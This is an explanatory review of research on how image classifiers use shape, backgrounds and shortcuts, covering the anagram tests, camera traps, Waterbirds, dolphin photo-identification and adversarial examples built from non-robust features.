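Training on repainted pictures gives a network a strong shape bias but barely changed the configural shape score. The same was true of training against adversarial changes and of switching off all but the most active units in each layer. Across all 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and the configural shape score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

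An earlier measure from the same laboratory showed the same pattern without any anagrams. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, compared a network's internal response to a photograph with its response to altered versions. Moving, rotating or resizing the object preserves its shape, while cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces destroys it. Their index subtracts the second tolerance from the first:

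index = similarity after moving, rotating or resizing − similarity after shuffling

A perfect network would have an index of 1. Training on repainted pictures nearly quadrupled ResNet-50's shape bias but raised its index only from 0.242 to 0.250. The researchers found low to modest scores in all 92 models and concluded that networks in general were insensitive to configural shape. That conclusion was too broad, since only seven of the 92 were vision transformers, and the highest scores on the anagrams came from transformers that learned either without labels or from text.

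The configural shape score also correlates with other abilities more strongly than shape bias does. Its correlation with a network's reliance on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. Its correlation with resistance to visual noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. These correlations are suggestive, but many of the 86 models are different sizes of the same design, so they are not independent cases. Better training could also improve all these abilities at once without one causing another.

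### Cutting off distant patches in DINOv2

A high score shows that a network uses some information about how the pieces are arranged, but not how it does so. In a standard vision transformer, attention is the only step that passes information between patches, so an experimenter can block some of this exchange and see how performance changes. Doshi and colleagues did this with the DINOv2 model in the table. The model has twelve layers and divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. It also has a class token, an extra list of numbers that belongs to no patch and gathers information from the whole picture for the classifier.

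The experiment had these steps:

1. The researchers chose one layer and left the others unchanged.
2. In that layer, they let each patch receive information only from patches within one or two steps of it, counting along rows and columns.
3. In a separate run, they did the reverse, so that each patch could receive information only from patches farther away.
4. In both runs, the class token could still draw on every patch.
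5. They compared the class token with the one from the unaltered network, and computed the configural shape score again.

When patches could use only their close neighbours, the class token changed a great deal and the score fell sharply, especially in the middle layers. Almost nothing changed when they could use only distant patches. The transformer trained on labels depended less on distant patches. The researchers conclude that exchange over a distance of more than two patches is both necessary and sufficient to maintain DINOv2's score.

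The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion well, because it intervenes on the network itself. But two patches span 28 pixels and a square of the anagram is 64 pixels wide, so some of the "distant" patches that were blocked from exchanging information were in the same square. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network relates the animal's head to its tail.

The two conditions also removed very different amounts of information. Away from the picture's edges, 13 patches are within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself, and 243 are farther away. Blocking 243 of 256 patches would probably do more damage than blocking 13 even if distance didn't matter. The transformer trained on labels provides a partial control, since a similar restriction changed its class token less. A better control would let each patch use 13 patches chosen at random from the whole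 picture.

Blocking distant exchange in only one layer can also understate its effect, because other layers may compensate. The researchers therefore blocked it in every layer before a given point, or in every layer after that point, in DINOv2 models of four sizes. The middle layers again made the largest difference to the final class token.

### From squares to animals, layer by layer

This method works only on networks with attention. To include convolutional networks, Doshi and colleagues compared how similarly a network responds to two pictures at each layer. They used three kinds of pair, with 60 examples of each:

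| Pair | Same squares? | Same animal? |
|---|---|---|
| A wolf and the elephant made from its squares | Yes | No |
| A wolf and an elephant made from other squares | No | No |
| Two wolves made from different squares | No | Yes |

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another transformer that learned from pictures and text, the wolf and elephant made from the same squares were the most similar pair. The two wolves started to become more alike just past the middle of the network and were the most similar pair in the later layers. By the end, sharing the same squares made no difference to similarity. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same squares were the most similar throughout, and showing the same animal added only a little similarity.

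The change across layers is more informative than the final layer, since any network that labels both wolves correctly must represent them in a similar way just before the label. EVA-CLIP's early layers represent the pieces, while its later representations depend on how the pieces fit together. This is roughly what the textbook account predicted for all deep networks, but ResNet-50 mostly doesn't show this change, even though it has fifty layers.

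### Labels, captions and the position of a patch

Doshi and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from training that rewards agreement between a part of a picture and the whole. In DINOv2's training, a "student" copy of the network receives a small crop of a picture and learns to match the output of a "teacher" copy, which receives a larger crop. Training on captions may have a similar effect, since a caption describes the whole picture even when the network is given only part of it. Training to restore missing pixels, as some other self-supervised networks do, apparently isn't enough by itself.

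The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Hermann and colleagues attributed texture bias to small crops, and DINOv2's student could also match its teacher's output using only an animal's fur, unless that output contains details the fur doesn't reveal, such as the animal's pose. DINOv2 and SigLIP also learned from different pictures than the transformer trained on labels, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the training task from the effect of the data.

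The researchers also found that a transformer's design greatly affects its score. A standard vision transformer marks each patch with its position in the picture. Other versions use the relative positions of patches when computing attention. One method, rotary embedding, rotates each patch's numbers by an angle that depends on the patch's position, so that the match between two patches depends on their distance and direction. The researchers tested five such variants of the transformer that learned from labels. The standard version scored 23.61%, the simplest variant scored 38.89%, and the best scored 52.77%.

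That is more than half of the gap to SigLIP, achieved without captions or self-supervised training. If the variants were otherwise trained the same way, the standard transformer's low score was partly due to how it encodes position. Elder's guess about broader tasks can't be the whole explanation, because these networks learned only to name categories.

### Follow-up work in 2026

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), also from Harvard, examined what DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labels do with position. It used 5,000 ImageNet pictures and split the numbers for each patch into three parts:

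patch = overall average + effect of position + content

The effect of position is the average of the patch's numbers at that place in the grid over all the pictures, minus the overall average. Content is what remains. In the early layers of both networks, a simple classifier could identify a patch's position almost perfectly from its numbers. DINOv2 kept this information into later layers than the other network did. By the middle of the other network, the layout of positions had collapsed from a grid to nearly a single line, which would make it hard to check whether one part is above another or beside it. DINOv2's attention also combined content with position more often.

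This fits the anagram scores, but the two networks differ in both training data and training task, so comparing them can't establish that keeping the grid causes the higher score. *When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract from the same group (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that removing the influence of context in the middle layers makes the score collapse. That result is stronger evidence about the exchange between patches than about the grid.

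Two papers outside this line of research offer more general support. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) cites the anagrams alongside evidence that, in self-supervised transformers, the patches most closely related to a given patch tend to lie on the same object. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that recent studies increasingly find shape-based processing in vision models, in contrast to the older results on texture. Neither paper replaces an independent repetition of the anagram test. For example, a network could group all the patches of a dolphin together and still be insensitive to how they are arranged, such as which end the flukes are on.

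### Using an arrangement without knowing the reason for it

The anagrams are hard to reconcile with the idea that SigLIP and DINOv2 only add up small patches. At least for some pictures, these models also respond to how the parts are arranged, which is a step from surface features toward principles. But one could still argue that an arrangement is just a larger surface feature. In training pictures, a trunk below a pair of large ears goes with the label "elephant", and a network can use that combination without capturing why the two go together.

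The test also does not show how much of the arrangement a network needs. With nine possible answers, two or three neighbouring squares that form a face might be enough to pick out the wolf. The network would then be sensitive to the arrangement of the face but not the body. Keeping the squares of the face together and rearranging only the rest would help check this. A network that used the whole body should become less confident, while one that used only the face should hardly change.

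The test also doesn't show whether a network has learned how an arrangement can vary. A dolphin's flukes may appear above its head in a photograph of a dive, and its flippers may disappear behind its body when it turns. Someone who understands the animal as a solid body can predict these changes without having seen similar views, which someone who has memorised common layouts can't do. The anagrams can't distinguish these two kinds of knowledge, because the researchers' text descriptions specified a "well-shown" animal and the pictures mostly had to show a recognisable pose.

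*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes a test that comes closer. It adds shading and internal contours to outlines of objects seen from typical and unusual angles. How much these additions help people depends on the angle, probably because people use them to form a three-dimensional model of the object. If the additions helped a network equally at every angle, that would be evidence that the network doesn't form such a model the way people do.

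## Animals photographed in unusual places

The anagrams show animals on a plain grey background, so a network's score on them does not measure how much it relies on an animal's surroundings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels a commercial recognition service gave to three photographs of cows. For the photograph taken in an alpine pasture, the service gave "cow" a score of 0.99. For the two taken on beaches, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", and only one of the two lists included "mammal".

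This is the same case as the dolphin on the lawn, but with a different animal. Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence. Between 2018 and 2020, three research groups measured the effect on thousands of pictures.

### Camera traps at new sites

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when it senses heat or motion. No photographer chooses the scene, and each camera records nearly the same background every time. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with labels for 15 kinds of animal such as coyote and bobcat. They further trained an Inception v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on 13,553 pictures from ten of the cameras. One test set came from the same ten cameras on other days, and another came from nine cameras not used in training.

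| Accuracy | Same cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 91.9% | 80.4% |

These are averages over all pictures containing an animal. Beery and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and circumstance where a model does worst.

Cropping the photos to a box around the animal cut the gap between old and new cameras from 22 points to 11, so the surroundings probably account for a good part of it. The remaining 11 points are harder to interpret, because the box still contains some background and a new site changes more than the background. For example, some cameras use infrared and others a white flash. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

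Training on more pictures from the same cameras hardly improved accuracy at new cameras. In a supplementary run on cropped animals, accuracy was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. That makes sense if the network learns something about each site, because more pictures of the same bushes contain the same cue. Performance held up much better at new sites when the task was to find an animal than when it was to name it.

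Beery and colleagues conclude that current systems are "glorified pattern-matching machines". This goes further than their results support. A network that correctly classifies four out of five cropped animal images from a site not in its training data has learned a good deal about the animals.

### Fish on insect backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and insect, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. They then used a program to cut out the objects and paste them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one version, the new background came from the same class, so a fish might get the background of another fish. In the other, it came from a class chosen at random. Cutting and pasting leaves the same rough edges in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect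 of the background's class.

The most accurate of the five networks trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.8% of the original pictures, 85.4% of pictures with same-class backgrounds and 77.6% of pictures with random ones. Only 8 points of the 19-point drop between original pictures and random backgrounds depend on the background's class, because accuracy falls by 11 points even when that class is right. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds was between 6 and 14 points for the five networks trained on ImageNet, and between 13 and 22 for five trained on just the nine classes.

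Nobody knows why ImageNet training makes networks less dependent on the background. Its finer labels seem to explain little of the effect, although a network with separate labels for dozens of birds would presumably have to rely more on the bird itself. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on finer categories, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures made no noticeable difference.

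Backgrounds contain usable information. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of the original pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying from the background alone and also performed better when the background was misleading.

Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of objects could be misclassified as the background's class. They tried many backgrounds on each object and counted the object if any of them worked, so the figure measures the worst case for each object, not typical behaviour. The most effective single insect background made a network misclassify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. They don't report worst-group accuracy either.

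The dependence on background was also easy to reduce. A network trained on pictures of objects with random backgrounds scored 17.3 points higher on such pictures than one with ordinary training, although it lost some accuracy on the original pictures.

### Water birds on land

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds data set for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Each picture shows a photographed bird pasted onto a water or land scene, and is labeled water bird or land bird. The background usually matches the type of bird. The 4,795 training pictures include 3,498 land birds on land, 1,057 water birds on water, 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these pictures correctly and get the other 240 wrong.

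An ordinary ResNet-50 got 97.3% of test pictures right on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. Guessing between the two labels would get 50% right. Water birds on land make up about 1.2% of the pictures, so errors on them barely lower the average.

The same network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 water birds on land. It had apparently memorised many of the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder, average test accuracy was still 95.7% but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. That is far below what guessing would achieve, as expected if the network relies mostly on the background.

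### Backgrounds and newer models

These scores describe networks from 2018 to 2020. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, used a program to fill in the holes, and pasted other objects into the 1,137 empty scenes. Each scene kept the label of its original object, so they could measure how far that label was from the new object's label.

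They measured this distance with the weights that classifiers use in their last step. A classifier has one list of weights for each label, and labels that depend on similar features have similar lists:

distance between two labels = 1 − cosine similarity of their weights

The cosine similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and then averaged them.

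In all 35 models, accuracy fell as the distance grew, dropping by 9 to 19 points between the most similar scenes and the least similar. Cutting and pasting can't explain the drop, because every picture in the comparison was a composite. CLIP followed the same trend, so learning from captions had not removed its dependence on surroundings.

A classifier that adds evidence from the background to evidence from the object would behave this way. A scene that once held a similar object contains features that also raise the correct label's logit, while a scene that held a very different object raises the logits of other labels. The curve looked different when Bersch and colleagues took distances from a dictionary of word meanings, so the "semantic distance" in their title reflects similarity to a classifier more than similarity in meaning.

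As the scene became less related to the object, accuracy mostly fell for natural scenes but rose for some scenes with buildings and people's belongings. The drop is a problem for classifying wild animals, whose pictures mostly have natural backgrounds.

The models that Bersch and colleagues name, such as ResNet-50, EfficientNet and the original CLIP, are several years old. The result shows that many designs still in use have this dependence, but it doesn't show how strong the dependence is in the largest models of late 2026.

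There are some signs of progress with camera traps. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) used Beery and colleagues' American pictures and sets from New Zealand and Central Europe. It describes two methods, built from general models such as DINOv2 and ChatGPT, that did about as well as the best purpose-trained classifier at both familiar and new sites. A general model has not learned the bushes at any particular site, though it could still associate deserts with coyotes. Moving to another continent is a harder test, which *WildIng* (2026) studies using the American pictures and others from the Serengeti.

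### Why the easy cue wins

A shortcut is a rule that works on ordinary test pictures and fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a minimal example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the positions changed. The training pictures fit at least three rules: one based on shape, one on position and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favoured shape. (A convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut.)

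When several rules fit, networks tend to learn the simplest, a tendency called simplicity bias. A model with just two weights shows how it can arise. Suppose that one weight is for the background and the other for the bird, and that both cues are right in every training picture. The background is easy to detect, so it gives a signal of strength 3, while the bird gives a signal of strength 1. Both weights start at zero, and p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Gradient descent then changes the weights in proportion to

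background weight: 3 × (1 − p)

bird weight: 1 × (1 − p)

The background weight is therefore always three times the bird weight. Each cue contributes its strength times its weight to the logit, so the background contributes nine times as much as the bird. When the bird contributes 0.5, the background contributes 4.5, for a logit of 5 and a probability of 99.3%. By then the factor (1 − p) has shrunk to 0.007, and learning has almost stopped.

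For a water bird on land, this model's logit for "water bird" is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, which gives a probability of 1.8%. Its weight for the bird has the right sign, but the background outweighs it.

Exceptions in the training set counteract this reliance on the background. The model gets them badly wrong, so each one pushes the bird weight up and the background weight down. But with 56 or even 240 exceptions among 4,795 pictures, the effect is weak, and a large network can also eliminate those errors by memorising the pictures. Unlike the toy model, a real network has to build its bird detector in earlier layers, which probably gives the background an even bigger early advantage.

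Experiments on real training runs show the same order. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, used coloured digits like those of Arjovsky and colleagues. Their network picked up colour very early, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the pictures increased the network's reliance on colour, while using fewer pictures for each update reduced it. Their mathematical explanation assumes that the network contains separate parts for the two cues, which may not be true of ordinary networks.

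How reliable the easy cue is early in training also matters. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 picture and varied how often the texture matched the label. With ten labels, a 10% match rate is chance, so the texture carries no information about the label. At 75% it carries about 1.7 bits, and at 100% it carries the full 3.3 bits needed to identify the label. The researchers then tested two small networks on pictures whose texture belonged to the wrong label.

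| Match rate in early training | Right object | Label of the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The networks soon lost this advantage when the researchers trained them on pictures whose texture strongly predicted the label. After one pass through these pictures, the networks that had started out choosing the texture's label 10% of the time chose it 82.7% of the time, and after 48 passes they always did. Degrading the pictures did not prevent this as long as the texture still predicted the label. The textures were artificial and had nothing to do with backgrounds, but the result suggests that a recogniser trained on dolphins in varied places could lose the benefit of that variety if someone later adapted it using only pictures taken at sea.

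### The network had learned the bird

When a network misclassifies a water bird photographed on land, it may not have learned what water birds look like, or it may detect the bird but give it too little weight, as the toy model does. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) separated these possibilities by testing Waterbirds networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50.

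| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The second and third networks were trained on images whose backgrounds strongly predicted the correct label, and they relied on the background when there was one. Yet both recognised birds shown without a background almost as well as a network trained only on such images.

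Low worst-group accuracy can come from unfamiliar clutter as well as from a learned shortcut. The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned that water goes with water birds, yet on images with backgrounds it scored about the same as the network trained with the usual 95% match rate. The evidence for a shortcut on Waterbirds therefore comes from comparing the first three rows, where all the networks had seen backgrounds in training and only the match rate changed.

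Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's logits for a Waterbirds picture are close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. So at the level of logits, the network adds up its evidence much as the ten-cue classifier did.

If the network detects the bird but gives it too little weight, changing the weights should be enough to correct its mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the weighted sum in the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. This matched or beat the best existing methods on the standard tests. Minutes of retraining on a single graphics processor also made large ImageNet networks less dependent on backgrounds and texture.

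Park and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They froze seven sets of image features, including those of DINOv2 and a version of CLIP, and trained only a simple classifier on top. When texture was uninformative during training, the classifier named the right object in 56.9% of pictures where texture and object conflicted. When texture always matched the label during training, it named the right object in only 11.4% of them, using the same features.

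One objection is that the bird detector may not have come from Waterbirds. The networks were first trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird categories, so the network whose background always matched could have learned to detect birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues answer this objection with networks trained from scratch. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder-to-classify image below, such as a coat or a dress. The lower image determined the label. When the upper half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a simple classifier could use the network's features to identify the lower image almost as well as if the pictures had never had an upper half.

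The exception was that the network retained much less about the vehicle when the upper half always agreed and the lower half was a photograph of a car or a truck. An easy cue that is always reliable can therefore keep a network from learning a much harder one, and the sea is nearly such a cue for dolphins.

Saying that a network has "learned the bird" means only that the features it uses are on the animal. A network that added up small patches of feathers could also pass the test on a grey background.

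### Training for the worst group, or for invariance

Retraining the last layer is a repair. Other methods change the objective from the start. Plain training minimises the average penalty over all pictures, whereas the group-robust training of Sagawa and colleagues minimises the average penalty in the group where it is highest:

minimise over the network's weights: the largest of (average penalty in group 1, …, average penalty in group 4)

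In practice, the program gives each group a weight that rises when the group's penalty is high, and it scales each update by that weight. On its own, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only to 76.9%, and it did not improve it on a similar test with hair colour in portraits. This is because the network had memorised all its training pictures, which left almost no penalty in any group for the new objective to reduce.

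The method works much better when something prevents memorising, such as a strong penalty on large weights or stopping the training early. Sagawa and colleagues also built in the assumption that the program would make more errors on new pictures from small groups. With all settings tuned, the Waterbirds results were as follows.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
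| Plain | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Each group shown equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group-robust | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Most of the gain comes from showing the rare groups more often. The last 3.4 points of accuracy in the worst group come with a 1.6-point drop in average accuracy.

Invariant risk minimisation, the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues built on their invariance criterion, needs pictures from at least two environments but doesn't need to know which pictures are exceptions. The practical version adds a second term to the penalty:

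minimise: sum over environments of [average penalty + λ × (slope)²]

The slope measures how much the penalty in that environment would change if one multiplied all the network's logits by a number slightly different from 1. It is zero when the logits have the best size for that environment. The number λ sets how much the slope counts.

The coloured digits show why the extra term penalises unstable cues. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so the best logit for it is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single value makes the slope zero in both. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, so its best logit is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in each, and the extra term vanishes. Arjovsky and colleagues' method reached about 67% on the test where plain training had scored 17.1%.

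That success has not carried over to photographs. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and one of the method's inventors, David Lopez-Paz, compared it with plain training and about a dozen other methods on seven data sets, including one made from Beery and colleagues' camera traps. After careful tuning, no method beat plain training by more than about a point on average. This may be partly because a large network can fit every training picture almost perfectly, which makes the extra term vanish, just as it defeats group-robust training.

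Group-robust training has worked better, but it needs much more information. Someone has to know in advance that the background is the problem and label the background in every training picture. Retraining the last layer needs these labels for a smaller set of pictures. None of these methods would help if every dolphin in the collection were photographed at sea, because there would be no pictures of dolphins elsewhere to learn from.

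### Recognising individual dolphins

The best-known dolphin recognisers in practical use identify individual animals, unlike the classifiers discussed so far. Biologists track dolphins and whales by photographing them and working out which individual is in each picture. Matching the photographs from a one-year survey of spinner dolphins took more than 1,100 hours.

In 2022 the photo-sharing platform Happywhale ran a public competition to automate photo-identification, with 1,588 teams and $25,000 in prizes. *A deep learning approach to photo-identification demonstrates high performance* (Patton, Cheeseman and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning model and tests it on 24 species. The model learned from 50,796 photographs showing the sides or backs of 15,546 animals. It had only one training photograph for 59% of the animals.

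The model is a convolutional network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for the same animal point in nearly the same direction and keeps those for different animals apart by a set margin. To identify the animal in a new photograph, the program finds the training photographs with the most similar lists, and it labels the animal a new individual if none is similar enough. The network also learns to identify the species, so that what it learns from well-photographed species can help with rare ones.

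The model makes five guesses for each test photograph. It scores 1 if the first is right, 1/2 if the second is, and so on down to 1/5, or 0 if all are wrong. The average over 21,192 test photographs was 0.869. A model that was right at the first guess for 80% of photographs and at the second for another 13.8% would get the same score, so the average is not the percentage of photographs identified correctly at the first guess. Some collections scored above 0.95, including collections of common bottlenose dolphins, spinner dolphins and killer whales.

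The winning team had also added test photographs to the training set, labelled with the model's most confident answers, which raised the score by 0.016. Patton and colleagues therefore tested the model on two outside collections containing only animals it had not trained on. The model scored 0.99 on spinner dolphins and 0.83 on rough-toothed dolphins, better than on the same species in the competition. The spinner collection had only good photographs of animals with clear marks, so that part of the test was fairly easy.

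#### Did the test photographs come from other encounters?

A boat crew may take a dozen pictures of one dolphin in a minute, all with the same light, water colour and angle, and often the same neighbouring animals. If some of these pictures are in the training set and others in the test set, a model could match them by these shared features, using little detail from the fin. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) explains that the contests' organisers avoided the equivalent problem on land by keeping training and test cameras separate.

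Patton and colleagues do not state in their main text whether they kept encounters separate, only that the division into training and test photographs varied from one collection to another. Most of the test photographs of at least one bottlenose dolphin show a notch in its fin that is absent from the training photographs, so they were taken at a later date. Without a score for separate encounters alone, it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.869 depends on pictures taken moments apart.

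#### Which marks does the model use?

Indirect evidence suggests that the model uses the fin. It scored highest on species that biologists identify mainly by nicks and notches in the dorsal fin. It scored lower on several species that colour patterns also help to identify, and its scores were among the lowest for southern right whales, which people recognise by rough patches of skin on the head. But these species also differ in photo quality and in how many similar species the model could learn from.

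The case of the dolphin with the new notch is closer to an intervention. Six of its seven test photographs show the notch. The model identified the animal correctly in two of these and called it a new individual in the other four, though the correct name was among its five guesses each time. This suggests that the model relies heavily on the edge of the fin but also uses other cues. However, this is only one animal, and the light and water had presumably changed along with the fin.

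The main text reports no test of how backgrounds affect the model. To limit their influence, the team used programs that locate the animal to crop the training photographs to its body or fin, and showed the model the uncropped picture only 5% of the time. A crop around a fin still includes some water. Other tools restrict the view further. Each of those in *Artificial intelligence for right whale photo identification* uses one part of the whale, such as the head, the flukes or the scars near the tail. For a student project, *Automating photo-ID of Whales and Dolphins*, Rieker, Möslein and colleagues (2022) removed the backgrounds from Happywhale pictures altogether and reached about 60% accuracy in naming 26 species after very little training. They did not train the same network with the backgrounds left in, so their result doesn't show how the water affects accuracy.

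Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model has learned a dolphin's body plan, because notches, which are local marks, are the right features for telling one dolphin from another. The species labels are more relevant to body plan. The competition's photographs are public, so researchers could test both individual and species identification by pasting each animal onto water from another encounter and checking whether the model's answers change.

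## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Besides visible cues such as a notch in a dolphin's fin or the sea behind it, classifiers respond to patterns too faint for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reproduces a well-known example. Researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that it looked the same to people, but a network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum post, explains that the calculation used to adjust the weights during training can also show how each pixel affects the penalty.

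An altered picture made for one network often fools others too, and they may even give it the same wrong label. Many researchers had thought that these errors came from quirks a network picked up from its particular training pictures, but separate networks should not share such quirks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the networks share features that really do predict the label.

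### Useful, robust and non-robust features

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. The label y is +1 for one class, such as dolphins, and −1 for the other.

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to be positive for dolphins and negative for everything else.
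- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each picture, so that y × f(x + δ) is as low as it can be.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails that second condition.

A CIFAR picture has 3,072 numbers, which can be put on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature might add half of them and subtract the other half in a fixed pattern, giving a total of about +3 for dolphins and −3 for other pictures. That difference makes the feature useful for recognizing dolphins, but a change too small for people to see can reverse it. If every number in a dolphin picture changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and every change lowers the total, the total falls by 3,072/255, or about 12, from +3 to −9. A feature that told an all-white picture from an all-black one by adding up all the numbers would be robust, because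 its two totals are 3,072 apart.

The training penalty makes no distinction between the two kinds, so a network will use either.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs:

1. They trained a network on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.
2. They picked a target class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent every class to another one.
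3. They altered each picture imperceptibly until the network assigned it to the target class.
4. They gave the altered picture the target class as its label, so that to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

The table shows accuracy in the last step for CIFAR-10 and for a restricted version of ImageNet. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

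| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If the rule moves each class to the next one on CIFAR-10's list, every altered deer has the label "dog" and every altered dog has the label "frog". A network that learned from what people can see in these pictures would call an ordinary dog a frog and be wrong nearly every time. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned a lot from the imperceptible changes.

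This result is hard to explain if the changes only exploit noise. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discussion and Author Responses* that if the first network had relied on accidents of its training set, the second would have learned those accidents, which would not have helped it with new photographs. The patterns must therefore occur in ordinary dog pictures that neither network had seen, and in that sense they are real regularities of the data.

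Nobody altered the test pictures in this experiment, so the first network's answers could not leak through them, which was possible in Carter and colleagues' experiment with 5% of the pixels.

Another researcher, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was in effect copying the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights. They add that it may be copying the old one's features, but that this is consistent with their own hypothesis, since the copied features would be useless if they did not hold for new pictures.

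The same idea would explain why one adversarial example can fool several networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures with fixed targets. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Leaks and bugs

The result with random targets is weaker than it looks. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can shift it by at most 0.1. With random labels the feature at first has no connection to the label, but the alteration nudges it slightly towards "cat" in every picture labelled "cat". A new network could learn from this faint visible cue. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for such leaks on CIFAR-10 with a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the pictures with random targets.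 That is 13.5 points better than guessing, or about a quarter of the advantage that Ilyas and colleagues found, and a more capable classifier might have found more. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches their result for restricted ImageNet, not CIFAR-10.)

With fixed targets, the score was 6.8%, worse than guessing, because the visible features still strongly indicate the original class. The 43.7% result therefore holds and is the more reliable figure.

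*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran looked for image alterations that fooled one network but not ten others of the same design, then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. In the table, "shifted label" means the wrong label a network would give an image if it had learned from visible content during this training.

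| Altered pictures | Fool a newly trained network | New network gives correct label | New network gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, limit on total change | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, limit on total change | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Standard method, limit on change per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, limit on change per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

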